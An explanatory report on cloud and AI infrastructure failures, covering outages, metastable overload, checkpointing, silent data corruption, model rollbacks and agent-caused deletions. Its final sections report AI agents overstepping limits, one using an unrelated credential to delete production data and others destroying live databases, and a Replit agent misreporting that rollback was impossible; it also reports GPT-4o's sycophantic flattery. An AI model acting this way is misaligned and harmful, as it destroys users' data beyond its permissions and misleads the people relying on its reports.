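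Automation made one part of the outage last into the next day. Redshift, Amazon's database for analysing large amounts of data, automatically replaces a server when the server's credentials expire. Credentials expired during the outage, and Redshift tried to replace the servers, but no replacements could launch. The affected databases stayed offline, and AWS did not finish restoring them until 4:05 am on 21 October.

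Some customers also lost the ability to manage their systems or ask for help. Many who tried to sign in to the AWS management website couldn't do so until 1:25 am, and customers couldn't open or read support cases until 2:40. The support site had moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to skip a check of account details if the system behind the check didn't respond. But that system responded with invalid data, so the site blocked legitimate customers.

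### Circular dependencies

Two systems have a circular dependency when each needs the other to run or be repaired. At OpenAI, the repair to the control plane had to pass through the control plane itself. AWS may have had a milder case, since its engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before they could proceed with the recovery.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses its own security products to control which employees can open its internal tools. On 18 November 2025, a bad configuration file disrupted its network for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, another change cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for the repair in both incidents.

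Such loops are hard to find in advance. Cloudflare had spread its control plane over three data centres in Oregon so that it could survive the loss of one. When one lost power in November 2023, some critical systems still failed because they depended on that site in ways that were not obvious, and some newer products had not yet been moved to the three-site setup. Cloudflare had most of the control plane running again at a backup site after about six hours, but restoring everything took more than 40 (Cloudflare, 2023). Customers' traffic kept flowing, although at times they could not change their settings. Two years later, Cloudflare still had loops that it discovered only when they slowed a repair.

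### Failures that outlast their cause

A circular dependency explains why engineers can't get in, but not why AWS's management system stayed stuck after they had restored the address record. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "metastable failure" for this pattern, in which a failure persists after its trigger has gone because the system's own behaviour keeps it going. Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and other fields already knew about the problem.

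In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) found 22 such failures at 11 organisations in public incident reports. They also attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures. Companies mostly publish reports about their worst outages, so the share among ordinary failures could be much lower.

The usual mechanism is retries, where a program that gets no answer asks again. This is sensible if only one program does it. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can handle 35 requests in each time step and normally receives 30. The sender repeats any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The server catches up after a small surge, but after a larger one it never does, even when new requests fall back to 30 per step. It spends its time answering repeats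 of requests it has already dealt with.

The same thing can happen with leases. Suppose 100,000 servers all request new leases at once from a management system that can process 100 requests per second. Each request expires after 300 seconds, and its server then sends another. The system processes requests in the order they arrived and can't detect which have expired.

At 100 requests per second, the system needs 1,000 seconds to work through the full queue of 100,000. After 300 seconds it has granted 30,000 leases, and the other 70,000 requests expire. They stay in the queue, so the system spends the next 700 seconds processing them anyway. Meanwhile, the 70,000 servers have sent new requests, which joined the queue at 300 seconds and expired at 600, but the system doesn't reach the first of them until 1,000 seconds. From then on, every request has expired by the time the system gets to it,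 and the queue keeps growing.

Now suppose engineers empty the queue and admit 20,000 servers at a time. Each batch takes 20,000 / 100 = 200 seconds, so no request waits long enough to expire.

| Seconds since the start | Leases granted, all at once | Leases granted, 20,000 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 600 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |

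The system does no more work per second in the last column, but none of that work is wasted. The largest safe batch is 100 × 300 = 30,000, and anything close to that leaves no margin for a brief slowdown. Emptying the queue without limiting admissions would help only briefly, because the remaining 70,000 servers would all retry, 30,000 would succeed, and the queue would fill with expired requests again. AWS's engineers both limited incoming work and restarted machines to clear the queues.

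Letting work back in gradually like this is called throttled recovery, and it sometimes requires switching everything off first. Gupta describes how Facebook had to do this in September 2010, after someone saved an invalid setting in the company's central store. Every server holding a copy of the setting tried to fetch a valid one, sending the databases hundreds of thousands of queries a second. Engineers corrected the setting, but the servers treated each error from the overloaded databases as another invalid value, deleted their copy and queried them again. Facebook turned off the whole site, let the databases recover and readmitted users slowly. The site was unreachable for about two and a half hours. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that in many reports, only drastic measures such as a restart or cutting off communication ended the failure.

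OpenAI's login system failed in much the same way on 20 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) found that, after a temporary disruption, retries, caching and traffic routing amplified the overload and kept the service from recovering. Engineers reduced the load, moved traffic gradually to healthier machines and made cached answers last longer, so fewer requests reached the overloaded systems. ChatGPT recovered fully after about an hour and 40 minutes.

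A Microsoft outage that disrupted email, Teams and the Copilot assistant in dozens of countries on 12 and 13 November 2026 looks similar, but it may not be an example of the same problem. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) quotes a security consultant who says Microsoft reported that servers became unresponsive again when traffic returned. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) adds that some earlier recovery changes had not worked as expected. However, CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists a hidden Windows defect among the causes, along with a surge of redirected Teams traffic and gateway capacity that was offline. If the defect was still there when traffic returned, the servers failed again because nobody had fixed them yet.

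### Stopping a system through a failed control plane

A command to stop a system can fail for the same reasons as a command to repair it. A customer trying to shut down a rented AWS server at 1 am on 20 October 2025 might have been unable to sign in. A customer who could sign in might still have had the command fail if the lease on the physical machine had lapsed. In either case, the server would have kept running, and the customer could not have opened a support case to ask for help.

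The overload can start with traffic other than the customer's. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) notes that low-volume but critical services, such as health checks and configuration updates, use the same request-and-response pattern as busier ones, and that retry storms commonly cause outages in such systems. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that putting original requests ahead of retries could prevent the collapse in their simulation. A provider could likewise give stop commands their own queue, so that they don't wait behind thousands of start requests.

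Other ways of stopping a system don't rely on the control plane, but they are slow or incomplete. An operator could delete the system's address, but programs with a cached copy would keep using it, as OpenAI's programs did for up to 20 minutes. Closing the login system wouldn't remove people who are already logged in. On 21 July 2026, a provider's maintenance disrupted OpenAI's login database. OpenAI (2026) reports that new users could not sign in, while those already signed in kept using ChatGPT. The models also kept answering API requests.

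Automation can also undo a stop. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's engineers rolled back a faulty configuration and restored service by 2:50 am. The deployment system was supposed to block the faulty version, but a bug stopped the block from working, and an automated deployment restored the configuration at about 4:24 am. The engineers ended the disruption with another rollback and a correct block (OpenAI, 2026). This configuration only disrupted the service, but if the engineers had been withdrawing a harmful version of a model, the same bug could have returned it to users an hour and a half later.

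Kubernetes likewise replaces programs that stop, to keep a chosen number running. Stopping them for good therefore normally means changing that number, which requires the control plane. Mauskop notes that if the control plane is down, Kubernetes no longer recovers automatically from the loss of a machine. Someone could then stop the work on a server by cutting its power through its BMC, but they would have to change the instructions before the control plane came back. A system could instead stop itself whenever it lost contact with its operators, but under that rule the AWS failure might have shut down a whole region of healthy servers.

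### What the remedies cost

A staged rollout applies a change to a few machines first and continues only if they stay healthy. It could have confined OpenAI's December outage to a cluster or two if the first stage had included a large cluster and lasted longer than the 20 minutes for which cached addresses hid the damage. Six stages of half an hour each would take three hours, which is a minor delay for a monitoring tool but a serious one for an urgent security fix. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December began with a change that staff had rushed out to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. They used a system that delivers new settings to most of the company's servers within seconds. Cloudflare now considers such speed useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

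Releasing changes in stages also takes a lot of engineering. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* follow-up in 2026 describes more than two quarters of intensive work on this and related protections, including a new system that releases settings gradually and reverses them if something breaks. Before that, each team had to arrange staged releases for its own settings, and many didn't. OpenAI promised better phased rollouts after December 2024, staged rollouts for network settings in June 2025, and longer testing periods for configuration changes in July 2026. This suggests that companies tend to extend the practice to one kind of change at a time, often after that kind has caused an outage. An emergency stop has to skip the stages, so its makers need to test it especially well beforehand.

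Throttling blocks some requests that could have succeeded. AWS could launch servers again from 5:28 am but didn't lift its last limits until 1:50 pm, and in between, some customers got an error message when they could have had a server. The operator also has to decide whose work waits. For Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, AWS held back background jobs to favour requests that needed an immediate answer.

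Automatic limits can block the wrong traffic. On 23 July 2026, a provider's faulty network maintenance cut OpenAI's services off from one region. Soon after the services began to recover, the provider's automatic defence against floods of malicious traffic began dropping traffic in other regions. OpenAI could not lift this protection without the provider's help, and full recovery took about three more hours (OpenAI, 2026). Four days earlier, maintenance had reduced the capacity of a database in one region, and engineers had to redirect traffic by hand because OpenAI's software had not moved enough of it elsewhere (OpenAI, 2026).

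Separate emergency access needs spare capacity as well as a separate password, because an emergency account is useless if the control plane is too overloaded to respond. The operator has to reserve computing power that ordinary programs can't use, and it will be idle almost all the time. Someone must also maintain every emergency route. Cloudflare's emergency routes used to be open to only a few people and gave them limited tools. The company has since built backup authorisation for 18 key services and made the routes more widely available, which reduces security somewhat.

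Removing a dependency can take less work than building a way around it. After its 2022 failure, Render moved its DNS servers off the control plane's machines, which Mauskop says took a couple of lines of configuration. In May 2024 a monitoring tool overloaded several of Render's control planes, much as another did at OpenAI seven months later, but the services already running on Render's clusters continued. The change gives engineers more time to find a way in before users notice, though it doesn't provide one.

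Rehearsals take staff time and can cause a real outage. On 7 April 2026, after smaller exercises, Cloudflare ran a drill of its emergency routes with more than 200 people. AWS already tested its lease system at large scale, and after the outage it began building tests of how the system recovers. OpenAI promised in December 2024 to release bad changes on purpose, to run its services without a control plane and to practise replacing a whole cluster quickly. In June 2025 it was planning regular recovery drills, and in July 2026 it promised more testing for the loss of a region. Its outage reports describe these plans but don't give the results of any drill, so outsiders can't judge how much faster its engineers would now regain access.

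Engineers can predict some failures before they happen. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and small imitation services to predict when a system could get stuck. This is much safer than overloading a live control plane, and it could have exposed a problem like the one in the lease example. But engineers can only model the dependencies they know about, and Cloudflare discovered some of its dependencies only when a data centre lost power in 2023.

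## How is an interrupted AI workload restarted?

After engineers regain access to a failed machine, they still have to restart its work. An AI workload is either training, which changes a model's weights over weeks or months, or serving, in which a finished model responds to users' requests. One broken machine can halt an entire training run, but a serving system usually loses only some of its capacity.

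### Why one failure stops thousands of machines

In each step of a training run, thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) process different pieces of the training data and calculate how the weights should change to improve the model's predictions. The chips then combine these proposed changes, called gradients, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way before the next step begins. If one chip stops, the rest can't finish combining gradients and have to wait. In most large systems, all the machines then restart together from the last checkpoint.

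Failures become more frequent as a run uses more hardware, because each added part can break. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that GPUs use to communicate, cites an estimate that if the link between each GPU's network card and its switch lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a link fail within half an hour on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives 0.44 hours.

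Meta published a detailed record of such failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, the training run for its largest model, which used about 16,000 GPUs, stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware. Of the 419 unexpected stops, faulty GPUs caused 148, the GPUs' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Unexpected stops came every 3.1 hours on average (54 × 24 / 419), yet the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three stops needed significant manual work.

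That was already a large improvement on an earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, for which the company had spent 56% of the training time dealing with failures, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Results since Llama 3 have mostly been even better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% useful time over a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97% for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Google reached 93% for its Gemini 2.5 models, which it trained across several data centres, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). All of these companies are reporting on themselves and may not count lost time in the same way, so a difference of a few points means little.

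Meta's hardware also seems to have become more reliable. If each server holds eight GPUs, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected stops per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 for the later job. They credit earlier work on specific GPU faults and a policy of quickly removing GPUs that malfunction.

### From the stall to the next step

Recovery begins with detecting the failure. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, checks every machine often enough to detect a missing GPU in about 10 seconds and a crashed network card in about 30. Without these checks, the job would wait for a timeout of around ten minutes. Hangs are harder to catch because the processes stop without an error message and write nothing to their logs. ByteRobust therefore looks for indirect signs, such as ten minutes with no traffic between GPUs.

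The next task is to find the faulty machine, which is difficult in a hang because every machine is waiting for another one. ByteRobust records which function each process is running and groups the processes that match. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point, so a machine stuck somewhere else is a suspect. ByteRobust then removes the whole group of machines that share work with the suspects. On a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this because a longer search would leave thousands of GPUs idle. Meta uses a more precise tool that tracks which GPUs are waiting for which others. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

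An interrupted job can often restart without any machine being replaced. Across 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures, removing a machine that regular checks had flagged resolved 32.5%, and undoing a recent change to the training code resolved 9.2%. The share that a plain restart can fix varies a lot between systems. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of a 256-GPU system where it was 73%.

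If a machine has to be removed, a spare replaces it. ByteDance keeps warm standbys, which are spares that have already passed a self-check and have the necessary software installed. It estimates how many machines might fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which was four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. In its tests, restarting with standbys was almost 11 times as fast as putting the whole job back in the queue for machines.

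The machines must then reconnect and load the checkpoint, which contains the weights, the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how much to change each weight) and the run's place in the training data. Meta took 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000.

Loading can take much longer. Lablup, which sells software for managing GPU clusters, reports in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) that loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average during a training campaign on 504 GPUs. The machines read at only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum speed, so Lablup doubted that a faster network alone would help much. ByteDance avoids most of this delay by keeping checkpoints in the machines' own memory. Each machine also stores a second copy on a machine outside its group, so removing the whole group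 doesn't destroy both copies.

Last, the run repeats the work done since the checkpoint. ByteDance holds back non-urgent changes to the training code, for up to 24 hours by default, so that it can apply them when the next failure interrupts the run.

Lablup found that automatic restarts succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts (33%), each made up of several retries, compared with 12.5% of manual attempts. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automation and 3.3 hours without. The sample is small, and a retry can't help if the underlying fault remains.

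### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that a failure destroys, but in the simplest systems training pauses during each save. The best interval balances these two costs. Let *T* be the time between checkpoints, *s* the time each save takes and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving uses *s* / *T* of the run's time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys *T* / 2 of work, and this happens once every *M*. Together:

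share of time lost = *s* / *T* + *T* / (2*M*)

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where −*s* / *T*² + 1 / (2*M*) = 0. Solving for *T* gives:

best interval = √(2 × *s* × *M*)

At this interval the two losses are equal, and the total loss is √(2*s* / *M*). *SPARe* (2026) traces the formula to work by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006.

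In the Llama 3 run, *M* was 3.1 hours, or about 11,100 seconds. If a save takes 60 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 60 × 11,100), which is about 1,150 seconds or 19 minutes. At that interval, the run loses 5.2% of its time to saving and another 5.2% to repeated work. The table shows how much the run would gain from faster saves.

| Pause for each save | Best interval | Total time lost |
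|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 19 minutes | 10.4% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4.2% |
| 0.02 seconds | 21 seconds | 0.2% |

These totals leave out the time spent restarting. If each restart took ten minutes, restarts would take up a further 5.4% of the time, whatever the interval between saves. Meta lost less than 10% in all, so each save probably paused training for well under a minute.

The usual way to shorten the pause is asynchronous checkpointing. The GPUs quickly copy their state into the server's ordinary memory, then resume training while another process sends the copy to storage. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that this and related changes cut the pause by 77%, though for models that recommend content rather than language models. ByteDance went further by sending the data when the network was idle. On 16,384 GPUs, a conventional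 save paused training for about 13 seconds, while ByteDance's paused it for 0.02 seconds. ByteDance could therefore save after every step, which slowed training by less than 0.9%. That is more than the 0.2% in the table because background copying still takes some capacity from training.

Operators sometimes wait longer between saves than the formula's best interval. Lablup estimated a save time of 18 seconds and 56.2 hours between failures, which gives a best interval of 45 minutes. For most of the campaign the actual interval was about 134 minutes. The loss was 2.2% of the run's time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. When failures are rare, missing the best interval wastes little time, and doubling it raises the loss by only a quarter. The developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, derived the same formula in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) and saved every 48 minutes. That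 would be the best interval if, for example, a save took 48 seconds and there was one failure a day.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Failures strike at random, at a steady rate. Lablup's data did not quite fit this. Operators sometimes stopped a run just after a checkpoint, which cost almost nothing, while some unexpected failures came late in the interval and destroyed two to three hours of work.
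- Saving and restarting take little time compared with the gap between failures. If failures came every 18 minutes and a save took 60 seconds, the formula would give an interval of 6 minutes. *SPARe* cites a later formula that also counts the restart. With a ten-minute restart, it gives about 8.6 minutes.
- The checkpoint is sound, so that loading it really does return the run to a good state.

### Restarting only part of a run

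Changing how often a run saves checkpoints doesn't help much if restarting takes up most of the time between failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need ten minutes to restart. That would leave eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

One training system avoids restarting every machine by dividing its 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each holding a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 continue training. Once the failed group has its replacement machines, it copies the current weights directly from a healthy group. In its first step back, it does none of the work and contributes a gradient of zero, but it still applies the combined update, which brings it level with the others.

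In a test on all 98,000 GPUs, losing a group and taking it back stalled the whole run for about three minutes instead of ten. Of every 18 minutes, the run would then spend three stalled, seven with 11 of its 12 groups and eight with all of them:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This is a calculation from one short test, not a measurement over weeks of training. Meta had the resources to check the effect on the model's quality only on 256 GPUs, where it found no lasting harm.

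The improvement from 44% to 80% also depends heavily on the estimate that a failure occurs every 18 minutes. At the failure rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, again assuming eight GPUs per server. With a ten-minute restart, the cluster would then do useful work 80% of the time without the new method and about 93% with it.

Google uses a similar method with its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system continues with fewer chips after a local failure. This loses tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines would take ten minutes or more. The system then runs at about 97% of normal speed until the failed part returns.

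### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip calculates a wrong result and reports no error. It often comes from a tiny manufacturing defect that shows up only under certain conditions. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training workloads can trigger defects that would likely pass the factory's tests. Because the machines combine their gradients after every step, one chip's error can enter every copy of the model.

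Silent corruption is rare for any one chip but routine in a large run. Google expected it to affect its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run to silent corruption. In a later Meta job on 32,000 GPUs, corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 stops, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

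Restarting from the latest checkpoint may not repair a corrupted run. Suppose a chip begins to corrupt a run at 2 am, the run saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes, and engineers notice the problem at 10 am. All 24 checkpoints from those eight hours may contain damaged weights. Loading the latest one would then bring back the damage, and the faulty chip would add new errors if it were still in use. The engineers need a checkpoint from before 2 am and must repeat all the work since then. Keeping old checkpoints would help them do this, but saving more often would not. Old checkpoints take up a lot of storage. Lablup's run wrote about 1.3 terabytes at each checkpoint, and its storage use grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints.

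Going back that far isn't always necessary. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others skew later updates and leave lasting damage. The size of the first disturbance doesn't reliably predict which will happen. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training small language models. Some faults caused brief spikes in the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and others shifted the weights permanently. Altenbernd and Wiesner also designed a method that flags suspicious updates as they happen, so that the system can redo the latest step before the damage spreads. It worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than those that companies train on thousands of GPUs.

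Engineers have several ways to look for a faulty chip:

- They watch the training run for sudden changes. ByteRobust treats a fivefold rise in the loss or the gradients as a warning, as well as any result that isn't a valid number. Small errors can escape this check, and bad data or a software bug can set it off.
- They run diagnostic programs on the machines. At ByteDance, Nvidia's tool found only about 70% of the faults.
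- They give several machines the same calculation and compare the answers. Two healthy GPUs can normally differ slightly, so Meta first switches off some speed optimisations to make the results exactly repeatable. Any machine that still gives a different answer is suspect.
- They test machines that are idle, as Google did while training the first Gemini models.

When these methods fail, ByteDance repeats part of the training on small groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and one is faulty. The engineers first split them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the error appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. They then regroup the machines by taking every sixth one, and the error appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so machine 13 is faulty. This takes two rounds of tests instead of 24, but it works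 only if just one machine is faulty and the error happens again during the test. Wan and colleagues say that one faulty machine is the usual case, but they once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find faulty GPUs whose errors they couldn't reliably reproduce.

Google has since shortened the search for the faulty machine. In earlier runs it could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat a large number of possibly corrupt steps. *Gemini 2.5* describes a new detection system as one of the main advances in Google's training infrastructure since the previous generation.

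### Restarting a model that serves users

Copies of a model that answer users' requests run independently of one another, unlike the machines in a training run. If one copy fails, the load balancer sends new requests to the others. There is no training progress to lose, so the operator doesn't have to decide how often to save checkpoints.

Users can still notice the failure. Each copy of a large model often needs several GPUs, and losing one GPU stops that copy. *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on recovering such systems, explains that the failed machines also lose their cache of calculations about the text they have already processed. Another copy must redo those calculations before it can continue an interrupted answer. If one of four copies fails, each of the other three also gets a third more requests, which can cause an overload that keeps the service down after the original fault is gone.

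To restore full capacity, the operator has to start a new copy on free accelerators. Broken accelerators may not return to service soon. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and many of those failures require repair by the manufacturer. An operator without spare accelerators may have to take some from another model or wait.

Once it has the hardware, the new copy goes through a cold start, meaning it starts with nothing prepared. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured cold starts of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. A copy that was already running began to answer in less than a second. Five minutes is well within the insurer's four-hour recovery objective, so a shortage of GPUs would matter much more to the insurer than a slow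 start. But it is a long time for someone waiting for an answer, or for an operator trying to keep up with a surge of requests.

Loading the weights is often only a small part of the delay. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) timed each stage for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Compiling the model's code for the GPU | 24.4 |
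| Starting the inference engine | 17.2 |
| Measuring how much memory the cache can use | 12.6 |
| Starting the program's processes | 7.5 |
| Loading the weights | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **74.3** |

The server already had the weights on a fast drive and the serving software installed. A server that had to download the weights first would have taken longer.

On this system, loading the weights instantly would save only 9% of the start-up time, while avoiding the compilation and the memory measurement would save half. The paper therefore proposes doing some of the start-up work in advance and sharing the results between servers, so that each new copy doesn't repeat it.

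Other methods do focus on the weights. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes PISeL, which starts computing with a model's first layers while later ones are still arriving. The survey also covers HydraServe, whose designers report cold starts 1.7 to 4.7 times as fast as those of earlier systems. If a 70-billion-parameter model sped up by the same factor, its 160 seconds would fall to between 34 and 94 seconds. Researchers measured these gains on different hardware and against different baselines, so the figures don't show which method is best.

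An operator can avoid cold starts by keeping spare copies of a model running, but each copy occupies expensive GPUs. Providers that offer many models can't do this for all of them, so cold starts mostly affect models that few people use. These can include an earlier version that the developer has kept for a rollback. If no copy of that version is running, the developer has to find GPUs and load its weights before it can replace a faulty newer version.

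## What can be restored after a bad update, a deletion or the loss of a data centre?

A replacement server is useful only if someone still has the right model version and data to put on it. After a bad update, the earlier version usually still exists, and the hard part is noticing that users need it back. After a deletion or the loss of a data centre, recovery depends on whether a copy survived and who can access it.

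### Releasing and rolling back a model

In a staged rollout of a new model version, the load balancer first sends perhaps 1% of requests to a few copies running it, called canaries. Engineers raise the share if errors, speed and users' ratings stay normal. While copies of the old version are still running, engineers can roll back just by sending requests to them again, which can take minutes.

A rollback is slower once the new version has taken over the old copies' GPUs. If a model needs 1,000 copies and the developer has spare GPUs for 50, engineers can start 50 copies of the earlier version, move users to them, shut down 50 copies of the new version and use those GPUs for the next batch. If each cold start takes five minutes, as it can for the largest models, the 20 batches take at least 100 minutes, and checks between batches add more.

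A model's answers depend on its weights, but also on the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), the inference engine and its settings, and how requests are routed. Engineers can restore the earlier behaviour only if they have kept all of these and know which one changed.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that served the models.

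| What went wrong | Began | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Fix deployed on 4 September, on every platform by 18 September |
| A wrong setting put stray characters in answers, such as Thai in an English reply | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
| New code triggered a hidden compiler bug that could discard the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

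The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. Users' follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as their first message, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month.

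Rollback is useful because it can remove a fault that engineers don't understand, as the third bug shows. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related fault. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. The bug came and went depending on unrelated operations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the code there as a precaution.

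### Why poor answers are harder to notice than an outage

Automatic monitoring counts errors, and a poor answer, like a harmful one, doesn't register as an error.

Suppose one request in 1,000 normally returns an error, and a fault makes another 0.8% fail. A sample of 1,000 requests would then contain about nine errors instead of one, which an automatic alarm could easily catch. Now suppose the fault makes 0.8% of answers bad instead, and users normally rate 5% of answers as bad. The share of bad ratings would rise to about 5.8%. In a sample of 1,000 answers, chance alone typically moves that share by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction, so the rise would look like normal variation. Engineers would need about 7,400 rated answers before the rise was three times the typical chance variation, or about 118,000 if users noticed only a quarter of the extra bad answers.

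Anthropic also had problems specific to language models. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a test question could still be right. Privacy rules made the bugs harder to reproduce by limiting which conversations engineers could read. The company has promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

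### A model that users liked too much

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model sycophantic, though the update had no such bug. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had tested the update with automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on sessions with experts, and then with a small group of users. The evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

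The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the harm quickly because it didn't require loading a different model. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was therefore in wide use for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

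A longer trial with more users might not have caught this fault, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. A larger sample could have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

### Deletions by AI agents

After a bad update, the old version is still in storage. A deletion can destroy the data and its backups together. AI agents, which are models that can run commands and use tools, have deleted both at several companies.

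In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform, when the agent deleted his production database, which held live data. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway and it worked, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduces. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data he could restore. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

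Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, had a harder time in February 2026. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) explains how he used Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages, called a state file. The deletion took several steps:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no existing resources on its list and began to build duplicates.
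2. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two lists. The agent put the old file in place of the new one.
4. The agent then ran the command that destroys everything on the list. The list now included the live database with two and a half years of students' work.

Amazon's automatic snapshots, which are copies of the database at particular moments, disappeared with it. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, and the staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands without reviewing them. The agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

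On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It looked for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old.

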